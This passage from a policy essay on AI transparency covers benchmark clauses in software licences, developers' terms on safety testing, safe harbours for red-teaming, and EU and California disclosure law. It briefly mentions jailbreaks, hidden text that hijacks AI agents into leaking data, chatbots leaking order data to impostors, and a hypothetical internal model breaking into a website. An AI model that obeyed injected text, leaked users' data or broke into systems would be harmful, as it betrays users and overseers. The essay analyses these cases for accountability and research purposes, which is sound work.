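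A medium-sized hospital has enough patients for such a test. If it treats 2,000 patients a year and 7% have sepsis, it has 140 cases. A measured sensitivity of 33% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 41%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. Deciding which patients really had sepsis is harder, because automated definitions don't fully match the judgments of doctors who review the records.

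Auditors would have to follow particular warnings through the customer's organisation to learn whether they reach the people who need them, because validation can't show this. They could start with Epic's advice about the first hour, checking whether each hospital had received it and included it in staff training. They could then ask nurses what it means if a patient who arrived half an hour ago, with no blood count yet, has triggered no alert. If most nurses took this as good news, rather than as meaning very little, the warning would not have reached them.

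A supplier could also run an experiment in which every customer gets the usual technical report and a random half also get a one-page warning for staff. It could then compare how many customers in each group changed their settings and how many cases they missed over the next year. Fewer missed cases in the group with the warning would suggest that the usual report wasn't reaching the people who needed it. No difference would be harder to interpret, since customers might already have passed the warnings on or might have ignored the extra page. The auditors' interviews could help show which.

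The same audits should include customers such as recruiters, lenders and landlords, whose interests differ from those of the people their decisions affect. If recruiters who received a poor bias result changed or dropped the tool about as often as hospitals dropped a sepsis model that performed poorly, private disclosure would deserve more trust than we would give it based on recruiters' incentives alone.

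## Whether terms of use stop customers and researchers from publishing their own tests

Hospitals learned how badly Epic's first sepsis model could perform because researchers at the University of Michigan tested it and published the figures. Outsiders can also test many AI systems, since anyone with an account can send a model questions and count the mistakes. But customers and researchers use these systems under a contract, which may include a benchmark clause that forbids customers to publish their own test results or sets conditions for doing so.

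OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to forbid ordinary benchmarking. Developers are much stricter about attempts to get past a model's safeguards, although these could reveal many of the results that developers prefer to withhold.

### Where benchmark clauses come from

In 1982 David DeWitt, an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, developed a database system. To test it, he wrote the Wisconsin Benchmark with Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, ran it on several databases and published the results. Oracle's database was very slow, according to the technology magazine eWeek, and Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the head of DeWitt's department. Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* reports that Oracle wanted DeWitt fired. The company then added a licence term that stopped customers from publishing benchmarks without its explicit approval.

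Other suppliers copied the idea, and people in the industry now call any such term a DeWitt clause. According to Catoctin Data's *Don't Publish Database Benchmark Results* (2021), IBM, Microsoft and Oracle required prior written consent, even from someone who had only downloaded a free trial.

Benchmark clauses come in three main forms, illustrated here with invented wording:

- **Ban:** "The customer shall not benchmark the service or disclose the results of any benchmark."
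- **Consent requirement:** "The customer shall not disclose benchmark results without the supplier's prior written approval."
- **Reciprocal clause:** "The customer may publish benchmark results if it includes everything needed to repeat the test and lets the supplier test the customer's products and publish the results."

Under the ban, a customer breaks the contract by running the test, even if it never shares the result. A consent requirement lets the supplier approve flattering results and refuse the others, which may leave readers worse informed than if they had seen no results. The reciprocal clause mainly affects competitors. A hospital, for example, has no software for the supplier to test in return, so it gives up nothing by agreeing.

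Databricks, which sells data-processing software, adopted a reciprocal clause in November 2021, just after publishing a very good result for its own product and a poor one for its rival Snowflake. Databricks (2021) called benchmark clauses bad for customers and innovation and urged other companies to drop them. It also had a commercial reason to invite comparisons it expected to win. Small Datum (2021), a blog about databases, reports that Snowflake quickly replied with its own figures and said anyone could repeat its test for about $300. Snowflake then changed its terms in a similar way, according to Cube, another software company.

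An AI system can also include a product with a DeWitt clause, which restricts publishing benchmark results. Many companies connect a language model to a vector database, which finds passages similar in meaning to a question. When benchANT, a benchmarking company, looked into testing these databases, it found "DeWitt clauses everywhere". A company might therefore be free to publish how often its chatbot gives wrong answers but not how well the database behind it finds the right documents.

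### What AI developers' terms allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which take effect on 20 November, permit "model evaluation and benchmarking" but prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They define neither of the prohibited activities.

If the online shop in the earlier example built its chatbot on an OpenAI model, it could measure how often the chatbot gives the wrong deadline for returns. But if it tested whether the chatbot leaked order data to someone pretending to be staff, OpenAI could call that unsolicited safety testing. Yet the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement makes customers solely responsible for evaluating whether the model's output is accurate and appropriate for their use. A careful shop would therefore have good reason to run the second test, even though it might lose its account for doing so.

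ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to contracts, dates Anthropic's commercial terms to June 2025 in *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. The use restrictions it quotes prohibit reverse engineering and building competing products, but don't mention benchmarks. Anthropic's consumer terms, from October 2025, are broader. They prohibit bypassing the company's protective measures and conduct that could expose it to "reputational harms". An accurate but embarrassing test result could harm a company's reputation, so a cautious user might worry about publishing one, although Anthropic may not have meant the phrase to cover test results.

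*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five companies prohibited platform abuse, which often included breaching a model's guardrails. The researchers concluded that the terms would prohibit work on breaking guardrails even when its purpose was to find weaknesses.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other companies |
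|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Allowed (November 2026) | Not among the commercial use restrictions (June 2025) | At least one company that hosts other developers' models prohibits it (September 2026) |
| Publishing results | Not mentioned in the usage policies (November 2026), but business customers need permission to put OpenAI's name on their websites (May 2025) | Consumers may not expose the company to "reputational harms" (October 2025) | Microsoft required written consent for database results (2021) |
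| Safety testing | No unsolicited safety testing or circumvention of safeguards (November 2026) | Consumers may not bypass protective measures (October 2025) | Google and xAI prohibit platform abuse (November 2025) |
| Reverse engineering | Prohibited (May 2025) | Prohibited (June 2025) | Mistral prohibits attempts to discover its algorithms or weights (undated) |
| Suspension | For breaking the agreement or policies, usually with notice (May 2025); users can appeal (November 2026) | For breaking the use restrictions, with no liability for the customer's losses (June 2025) | xAI said it would suspend users who made sexual images of women and children (by January 2026) |

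OpenAI's "No Publicity" section, which restricts the use of its name, could unintentionally stop customers from publishing test results. Its main purpose is probably to stop customers from implying an endorsement, but read literally, it would prevent a customer from posting "OpenAI's model failed 23 of our 1,000 prompts" on its own website without written permission. The confidentiality section is less of an obstacle because it exempts information that a customer develops without using OpenAI's confidential material. A customer that writes its own prompts should therefore be safer than one that reuses prompts from a private OpenAI report.

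For most customers, losing access is probably a bigger threat than a lawsuit. Under the business agreement, OpenAI can claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, from a customer that breaks the use restrictions, but the total is normally capped at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, unless there was gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A shop that had paid $2,000 in that time would usually risk no more than that in damages. It could lose far more if OpenAI suspended its account during the Christmas season.

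Competitors face an additional restriction. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after finding that OpenAI's staff had used it while developing GPT-5, according to SQ Magazine, a technology site. OpenAI argued that benchmarking a rival's model is standard practice in the industry, and Anthropic replied that OpenAI had broken its terms. Benchmarking is hard to separate from product development in practice, because a developer that learns where a rival's model does better will try to improve its own.

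The lists of prohibited uses can obstruct research even when researchers don't try to bypass a safeguard. OpenAI doesn't allow people to use its models to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personal traits. The rule protects people from a dangerous use, but a researcher who wanted to show that the model makes such predictions in a racially biased way would have to ask it to make them. Davidson and colleagues also had trouble working out which of Google's several sets of terms applied. They analysed documents and didn't interview researchers, so they can't say how many projects such rules have stopped.

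### The permission check behind one benchmark

In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) tested eleven commercial AI systems on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts and databases. They wanted to name the systems in their results, so they checked the public terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, the companies that hosted the other models, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. They did this on 31 August and 7 September 2026, more than a month after testing began.

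The researchers found an explicit prohibition in only one company's terms. This company, which they call Provider P, hosts Qwen3.6-27B, a model that other companies also offer. The researchers withheld Provider P's name and raw output, and said they would name the company only with written permission.

The same model scored 26 out of 100 on a host called DeepInfra, 62 on CoreWeave and 68 on Provider P. DeepInfra accepted at most four images per request, while some tasks needed 13. CoreWeave advertised answers of up to 262,144 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) but stopped at 32,768. A company choosing a host would want to know about both limits. If DeepInfra and CoreWeave had prohibited benchmarking too, the researchers would presumably have masked all three names.

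Provider P's clause therefore hid which host scored highest. The researchers ran the test only once on each host, so the six-point lead over CoreWeave could be due to chance, but the lead over DeepInfra is much larger. Readers also can't repeat the test on Provider P because they don't know where to send the tasks.

Provider P prohibits running benchmarks, so the researchers may have broken its terms by running the test, even though they withheld its name. Withholding the name makes a complaint less likely, but a university's lawyers might not accept that as a reason to go ahead.

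The researchers found one ban among the providers of eleven systems, which suggests that explicit bans are uncommon for well-known AI services. But they chose the systems for a benchmark, not to survey the industry. They were also looking for explicit prohibitions, so a vague rule about reputational harm might not have counted. They warn that a private order form, in which a supplier and a customer agree their own conditions, may override the public terms. Such a form could give a large customer the right to publish, or impose a ban that nobody outside the two companies knows about.

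### Why suppliers want control over outside tests

A supplier can lose sales because of a flawed test. A rival might choose tasks that suit its own product, or an honest tester might use the wrong settings or an old version. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) sets out the suppliers' argument that reviewers who ask permission first can get the latest version and documentation, and so write more accurate reviews.

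The IB² results give this argument some support. Qwen3.6-27B scored 26 on DeepInfra and far higher elsewhere, so if Stenstrom and colleagues had tested it only on DeepInfra and reported 26 as the model's score, they would have made it look much worse. A supplier with a poor score would have other reasons to complain. Stenstrom and colleagues work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses and competes with some of the companies they ranked. They gave none of the companies a chance to reply before publication, and they keep the test questions private.

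But outsiders can also catch bad tests. Curated SQL, a blog about databases, recommends that testers publish their configuration and let others check the result, and that readers ignore anyone who refuses. In the IB² case, readers can judge the score of 26 because the researchers named the host and explained the four-image limit. If publishing required the supplier's consent, the supplier could suppress careful tests as well as careless ones.

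Suppliers have a better argument for restricting tests on live systems. The company running a chatbot can't easily tell a researcher's hostile prompts from a criminal's, since the words may be identical. A researcher who extracts another shopper's order also violates that shopper's privacy, whatever her motives. These are good reasons to require testers to use their own accounts and invented customer records, limit how many requests they send, and report a working attack privately before describing it in public. But they don't justify stopping a tester from publishing a failure rate once the company has fixed the fault or a reasonable time has passed.

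Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, found a less restrictive way to deal with outdated tests. In some products, it replaced its consent requirement with a request that customers contact it before running a benchmark to check that they had the right version. An AI developer could similarly ask testers to state the model version, settings and date, and offer to publish a reply beside the result.

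### What US law already forbids

Network Associates had told buyers, on disks and on its download page, that the "rules and regulations" for installing its software barred them from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its approval. It changed this wording because the New York attorney general was investigating the company. Network Associates had used the clause against the online magazine Network World Fusion, which reviewed six firewalls in July 1999, including the company's Gauntlet, although the company had apparently refused permission. According to eWeek, the company responded to the unfavourable review by quoting the clause and demanding a correction or retraction.

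A New York trial court ruled against the company in January 2003, but on narrow grounds. The decision in *People v. Network Associates, Inc* (FindLaw) explains that the licence agreement was complete by its own terms and didn't contain these restrictions. The court found that the wording could therefore deceive buyers into thinking the "rules and regulations" came from the law or some other authority. It prohibited the wording and ordered the company to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before restricting publication again.

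The court didn't decide whether every benchmark clause is unlawful. The company pointed out that other software suppliers used similar terms. A supplier that put a clear restriction in the contract itself might avoid the problem that decided this case. A trial court's ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

Congress gave individuals broader protection in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016. The Act voids any term that stops an individual from publishing a review, performance assessment or similar analysis of a seller's product. It applies to standard contracts that the individual had no real opportunity to negotiate. So it should protect someone who pays for a chatbot, asks it 200 tax questions and posts the error rate.

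A hospital or an online shop can't rely on the Act, because it isn't an individual. An employee who runs tests through an employer's account probably can't either. The Act also covers communicating an assessment, not running the test, so a developer can probably still forbid customers to run tests that bypass its safeguards, which are the tests developers restrict most.

Health care has a broader rule. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, ONC, the office that sets standards for health-record software, adopted a rule in 2020 that forbade developers of certified software from restricting communication about its security, its usability and users' experiences with it, among other subjects. Developers could still protect some intellectual property, but they couldn't stop anyone from reporting a hazard to a government agency. The rule covers organisations as well as individuals, so a hospital could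 share its experience with a flawed prediction tool from a certified developer. It doesn't help a hospital that buys a separate chatbot from an uncertified company.

A legislature could extend the same approach to other AI products. It could bar suppliers from restricting the publication of error rates and harmful failures, but let them protect source code and delay the release of working attacks. That would write into law the permission that the hospital in the earlier example needed, so smaller customers wouldn't have to bargain for it.

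### A safe harbour for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers voluntarily make two promises to researchers. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest that follows established practices for disclosing security vulnerabilities. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to close researchers' accounts for such research.

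A researcher needs protection from account closure as well as from lawsuits. Suppose a student plans to send a chatbot 1,000 prompts to find out how often it reveals personal data, but an automated system detects the pattern and closes her account after 12. A promise not to sue her doesn't help, because 12 prompts are far too few to estimate a failure rate. She also can't return a month later to check whether the developer has fixed the fault.

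The developer must also not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision to their "sole discretion", and the proposal's most important condition for a legal safe harbour is removing this power. Otherwise, a researcher who finds something embarrassing would depend on the company's goodwill. Someone independent could decide disputed cases, as with redactions in an embedded evaluator's report.

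Since then, OpenAI has invited some outside testing without making either promise in full. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a programme that rewards people who report certain safety faults, such as hidden text that hijacks someone's AI agent and makes it leak information. The public programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, though OpenAI sometimes invites researchers to private programmes for them on subjects such as biological risks. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't promise to refrain from legal action or to keep researchers' accounts open, and it doesn't mention when researchers may publish their findings.

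The programme's threshold could also exclude serious faults. OpenAI requires a hijacking attack to work at least half the time. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, even though someone who tried it on 30 people would very probably succeed at least once. OpenAI may accept other faults case by case, so it might still reward the report, but the researcher couldn't count on it.

OpenAI can also make exceptions to its usage policies for particular partners. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions a verification programme with its own eligibility criteria and gives an address for reporting harmful output. Under such arrangements the developer chooses whom to admit, much as it chooses an invited evaluator. They help the people admitted, but they don't give an uninvited critic the protection that the 2024 proposal was meant to provide.

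Davidson and colleagues suggest a standard "Research Use" addendum to developers' terms that would explicitly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, with appropriate ethical oversight. This could help the researcher studying biased crime predictions, whose work falls under a prohibited use rather than a security rule. But journalists and independent researchers often have no ethics committee to approve their work, so the addendum would need another way to include them.

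Researchers would still face limits under either proposal. A promise binds only the company that makes it, and Stenstrom and colleagues had to consider the terms of developers, hosts and an intermediary. A developer also cannot give permission on behalf of others, so if a researcher tests an AI agent on someone else's website, the website's owner can still object.

### How to find out what goes unpublished

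Outsiders have published many tests of named models, including several described earlier, so terms of use don't stop all such work. The few documented cases of enforcement involve unusual targets. Network Associates protested to a magazine that had already published, and Anthropic cut off a direct competitor. But a clause can deter researchers without being enforced. When a researcher reads it and drops the project, there is no record of the decision, and suppliers can still truthfully say that they have never sued anyone.

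Court records probably won't show much, because OpenAI's business agreement sends disputes to private arbitration. Developers could instead publish yearly figures on suspensions for safety testing, appeals from people who said they were doing research, and decisions they reversed. Suppliers that require consent to publish test results could report how many requests they received and refused. If they approved nearly all requests with good results and few with bad ones, customers would know to distrust the published benchmarks.

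A survey could count the tests that never reached the public. The people running it should ask researchers about the last test they planned, even if they abandoned it, because a survey of finished studies would miss those who gave up early. They could ask whether the terms led the researcher to change the method, hide a company's name or withhold a result, and whether the result was unfavourable. They should also ask about other causes, such as a lack of money or an uninterested editor. If 60 of 400 randomly sampled researchers had withheld a result because of the terms, the share would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 19%.

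People don't always know why they abandoned a project, so it would help to compare their answers with what happened when companies changed their terms. Databricks and Snowflake relaxed their benchmark clauses in late 2021. Researchers could count the independent benchmarks of each product in the two years before and after, then do the same for databases whose suppliers kept their clauses. If publication rose only for Databricks and Snowflake, the clauses had probably kept results from being published. Publicity around the two companies' dispute might also have attracted testers, so the comparison would be stronger if it included companies that changed their terms with less publicity.

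An AI developer could measure the effect of its terms more cleanly through an experiment with 200 researchers who want to examine its safeguards. It would give a random half of them a written legal and technical safe harbour and leave the other half under its usual terms. After a year, an independent group would compare how many tests each half had finished and published, and how many had caused real harm. If the protected researchers published many more results without causing more harm, the developer would have little reason to refuse the same protection to everyone else.

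## Whether the law can require disclosure without exposing secrets

A safe harbour would let researchers publish what they find, but it wouldn't give them the developer's own test results. A legislature can require the developer to disclose those results and can choose who receives them, so that a regulator sees the exact failure rate and the method while the public sees a summary.

The EU and California both have laws that require disclosure while protecting secrets. They protect secrets fairly well, because most of the detailed results go only to officials. They do much less to stop developers from withholding information that isn't really secret, and they give end users and affected people very little information.

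### Who must receive what

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or AI in medical devices. It places extra duties on the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) mainly covers large developers and catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

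The table shows the minimum each set of rules requires. A contract may give a customer more.

| Rules | Public | Regulator | Customer | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | A summary of the training content, but no test results | Test results, on request | Capabilities and limitations, if it builds the model into its own AI system | No test results |
| EU, most advanced models (Code of Practice) | A summary of the safety report, where necessary | A safety report before launch, and reports of serious incidents | As in the row above | Whatever is public |
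| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Instructions for use, for many systems | Technical documentation, on request | Accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups | Whatever the customer passes on |
| California, large developers | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use, and critical incidents | Whatever is public | Whatever is public |

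Regulators have the strongest claim to see test results. *Article 53* of the EU AI Act, in the current text published by the European Commission, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document how it tested the model and what it found. The developer must give this documentation on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed account of the evaluations and any red teaming. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

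Article 78 requires officials to keep what they receive confidential. Margoni and King explain that this limits what officials may pass on but doesn't excuse the developer from handing over the documents. A developer can't refuse to show the AI Office its virology scores just because it regards them as trade secrets.

Firms that build on a model get less. The developer must give them enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII*, a copy of that part of the Act, lists the minimum. The list includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its number of parameters and the kind of data used to train and test it, but doesn't mention test results. A firm that makes recruitment software could therefore learn where the test data came from without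 learning how the model scored on it.

The general duty may fill some of that gap. If a model misreads foreign qualifications in one in five cases, a recruitment software firm can hardly have a good understanding of the model's limitations without knowing that. But the developer could argue that a warning without the error rate is enough.

The online shop in the earlier example would probably get nothing under these rules. It bought a finished chatbot instead of building one on a model, and a customer-service chatbot isn't normally high-risk, so the shop depends on its contract. Its shoppers gained one right in August 2026, when chatbots had to start identifying themselves as automated, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They still don't learn that the chatbot leaks order data to people who pose as staff.

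Customers will get test results for high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* lists what the instructions for use must contain, including the system's measured accuracy, the circumstances that could lower it and the foreseeable risks to health or fundamental rights. When appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for the groups of people it will be used on. A recruiter could then see whether a tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

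These duties were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the amending law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 13 is written for the recruiter, not the applicant. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 also requires developers to put the instructions for many high-risk systems in a public database. An applicant who knew which tool had rejected her might eventually find the figures there.

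### One form for several recipients

Most large Western developers follow the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through a voluntary code. Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab48.

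The code includes a documentation form that shows whether each item is intended for the AI Office, national authorities, firms that build on the model, or more than one of these. The firms should get their items without asking, while officials have to submit a request that gives a legal basis and a purpose and covers only the items they strictly need.

The form can also give recipients different levels of detail about the same fact. Only the AI Office gets a model's exact number of parameters, while national authorities and firms that build on the model get a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. These firms also get a general description of the model's architecture, but only officials get the reasons behind the main design choices.

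A developer could treat failure rates the same way. It could tell the AI Office that its chatbot failed on 2.3% of hostile prompts, hand over the prompts and the method, and tell customers only that the rate was between 1% and 5%. Competitors would learn almost nothing about the test from that range, but a shop using the chatbot could still estimate how many failures to expect.

Signatories also promise to answer further questions from firms that build on their models, normally within 14 days, if the firms need the information to understand the model or comply with the Act. They keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, so someone investigating an accident in 2030 could check what the developer wrote at launch. The code only encourages them to consider publishing any of this information.

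Developers of the most advanced models have a further duty to write a safety report. Under the commitments reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), the signatory sends the AI Office this report before a model goes on the market, describing the model's risks and how the company assessed and reduced them. The signatory then publishes a summarised version "as necessary".

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires publication only where it is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and it lets the signatory leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The signatory is the first to judge whether publication is needed, and it could argue that it isn't because the AI Office already has the full report. Critics could reply that the AI Office has limited staff, and that outsiders have found errors in developers' tests before,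 as they did when they repeated Meta's cyberattack tests using better methods to draw out the model's abilities.

The safety report is also tied to placing a model on the market, so a model that never leaves the company may not need one. The commitment to report serious incidents, however, covers a model's whole life. If an internal model breaks into someone's website, the company should report the break-in to the AI Office, but the office may never have received the test results that could have predicted it.

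### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

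Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One was about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after launch. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 instead links the figure of more than 30 to the safety questions, so it isn't clear how many developers had to explain their safety testing.

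The Commission hasn't named the companies that received requests. On 11 October it was still reviewing replies, and a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. A month earlier, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told journalists that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

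So far, outsiders can see that the AI Office asks questions, but not whether the answers include test results that developers had kept from the public. Without revealing any secrets, the Commission could publish how many developers answered in full, how many had tests missing and how many changed a model afterwards. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on someone else's model, so a recruitment software firm that waits two months for an answer can now take the matter there.

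### California, New York and the draft audit rules

California requires developers to make more public than the EU does, but about a narrower subject. SB 53 requires certain developers to put a safety framework on their websites and publish a report before they release a new advanced model, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents. A large developer's public report must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.

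These rules would not normally cover a chatbot that leaks order data or a recruitment tool that rejects too many women, and they may not cover small developers. The legislature accepted in its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

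SB 53 also covers models that never go on sale. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), large developers must assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send summaries of those assessments to the state, every quarter unless they set another reasonable schedule. A model like Anthropic's Model 2, which employees use heavily and customers can't buy, could appear in such a summary, but the law doesn't require the developer to publish the summary.

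The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A developer that ran ten tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons and published only the three reassuring results might therefore break the law, even though each published figure was true.

Developers may redact their public documents only as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed, justify removing it, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator or court may later be able to compare the two versions, and a company that expects this has some reason to redact honestly.

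Hattingh compared draft laws from four states in September 2025 and found that those in New York, Michigan and Illinois let the attorney general ask for the unredacted safety document. California's draft did not give the attorney general this power. None of the three drafts that granted the power required the attorney general to use it, or explained what the state could do if it disagreed with a redaction. New York later revised its bill, the RAISE Act, so the details of its final rules may differ. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

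The Illinois and Michigan drafts had the strongest check, an outside audit at least once a year. The auditor would examine whether the developer followed its own safety document and, to a lesser extent, whether the document complied with the law, including the rules on redaction. That should stop a developer from redacting a paragraph for no reason. Hattingh doubts that it would do much in unclear cases, because the developer chooses the auditor, and deciding whether a test method is a trade secret takes evidence and legal argument. An auditor with a long checklist is also unlikely to spend much time on a single redaction.

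### Whether a reader can judge a redaction

Anthropic aims to give brief reasons for its redactions, but the table of contents in its February 2026 risk report includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]" without giving the appendix's subject or the reason for removing it. Readers can't tell whether the appendix contains a bad test result or instructions for an attack.

A ground alone wouldn't help much either. "Removed for public safety" is what a developer would write above instructions for growing a pathogen, and also what it could write above an embarrassing list of ways in which its monitoring had failed. To judge a reason, people need to know something about the material it applies to. Here are two invented notes for the same missing pages:

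- "Section 6 redacted to protect trade secrets."
- "We removed four pages that explain how we generate tasks for our sabotage test. A competitor could copy the method from them. The number of tasks, the success rate and all known failures are in section 5. The removed pages contain no other results."

Readers of the first note can only decide whether to trust the company. The second note reveals nothing useful to a competitor, but it contains a claim that somebody could later check against the full text. If the claim were false, SB 53's rule against misleading statements might apply.

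Even the second note comes from the developer. METR and Redwood Research did better in their report on the Hugging Face attack, because they had read the removed passages and explained how much the redactions mattered. Neither the EU's code nor SB 53 requires such a statement from an independent reader, although it would take little effort and reveal no secrets.

### Two repairs

Hattingh criticised the breadth of trade secrecy. He also criticised the bills for giving states no procedure for contesting a redaction, so in practice a claim of secrecy was enough to keep information redacted. He proposed a fix for each problem.

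His first proposed fix is a public-interest exception. A developer couldn't use trade secrecy to remove information needed to "reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them, but could still remove it for another reason, such as security. Legislators could also list what always stays secret, such as model weights, and what developers must always publish, such as enough detail about a test to judge whether it was adequate.

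The second repair is to have the attorney general review the developer's redactions. The developer would submit them with its reasons. If a redaction looked unjustified, the developer would get a hearing and a chance to propose another way of giving the public the information, and would then publish the corrected document. The law could make these reviews compulsory or optional, and could assign them to an independent body instead. US rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge claims of secrecy, and members of the public can petition for a challenge.

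Governor Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks after the article appeared. The law includes neither repair.

Keller and Aplin object that nobody can predict what exceptions cover, and their objection applies to wording as vague as "reasonably inform". But the vagueness matters less if the exception comes with a procedure for deciding individual cases, because developers could learn from the decisions. Hattingh accepts that the exception might change little without a procedure.

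Developers could also get around the exception. If a company could no longer withhold a passage as a trade secret, it could call the passage a security risk, and an attorney general's office without technical staff might not dare to disagree. The company could also leave the passage out of the document from the start. Hattingh cites developers' freedom to choose what to include as a reason the exception wouldn't be a burden, but that freedom also makes the exception easier to avoid. A law that lists the minimum contents of a report, such as the number of tests and the outcome of each, would be harder to avoid.

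### The constitutional objection

A more serious American objection comes from the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Courts treat trade secrets as property, and publishing a secret destroys its value. A developer could therefore claim that a disclosure law takes its property.

Whether an AI developer would win a takings claim over forced disclosure probably depends on what it had reason to expect. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, Monsanto had given pesticide data to the Environmental Protection Agency, some while the law promised secrecy and some after that promise ended. The two groups of data were much the same kind, but the Supreme Court treated only publication of the first as a taking, because Monsanto had submitted it under the promise of secrecy.

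A lower court went further in 2002, when it struck down a state law that would have let officials publish the ingredients of tobacco products to protect public health. Although nobody had promised Philip Morris secrecy, the judges found that the company could expect it because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

Hattingh warns that if the first AI laws let developers redact every trade secret, developers may later argue that they invested billions in the belief that this would continue. California's SB 53 allows such redactions, so developers there can already start to rely on them. A legislature that wants to require more disclosure in 2030 would be wise to state in law now that trade secrecy may have to give way when people's safety depends on the information.

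A state can avoid the constitutional problem by offering something in return for disclosure, such as a registration or protection from some lawsuits, so that the developer chooses to disclose. It can also pay compensation, though the value of a secret test method would be hard to calculate. The constitutional objection is weak for failure rates, which developers mostly want to hide from customers, not competitors. The risk is greatest for test methods, which the public needs in much less detail.

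EU law puts fewer obstacles in the way of mandatory disclosure. The Trade Secrets Directive allows disclosure wherever EU or national law requires it, and Margoni and King note that trade secrecy has no settled basis in the EU's fundamental rights. They also cite a survey of 2023 case law by the EU's intellectual property office, which found that courts routinely rejected vague claims, such as that "all company information" was secret. If the public gets few test results under the AI Act, that is mostly because legislators didn't require developers to publish them, not because secrecy law prevented it.

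### Evidence in court

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, someone harmed by an AI system may be able to go through a national court to get test results that neither the public nor the customer has seen. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

Suppose a health app tells a woman that she can safely combine two medicines, and she ends up in hospital. She must first show that her claim is plausible, for example with the chat log, her prescriptions and a doctor's report. She can then ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the app's advice on drug interactions. The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must consider the developer's trade secrets and other people's confidential information.

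If the evidence contains a secret, the court can limit who sees it. In *RegioJet*, a competition case cited by Oxford Law Blogs, the EU's Court of Justice recognised that national courts may use "confidentiality rings", in which only certain people, usually lawyers and experts, can read the documents. For the health app, an expert could read all 500 test questions, while the patient and the public learned only that the app gave dangerous advice on 30 of them.

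If the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. The developer can try to prove otherwise, and the patient still has to show her injury and connect it to the defect.

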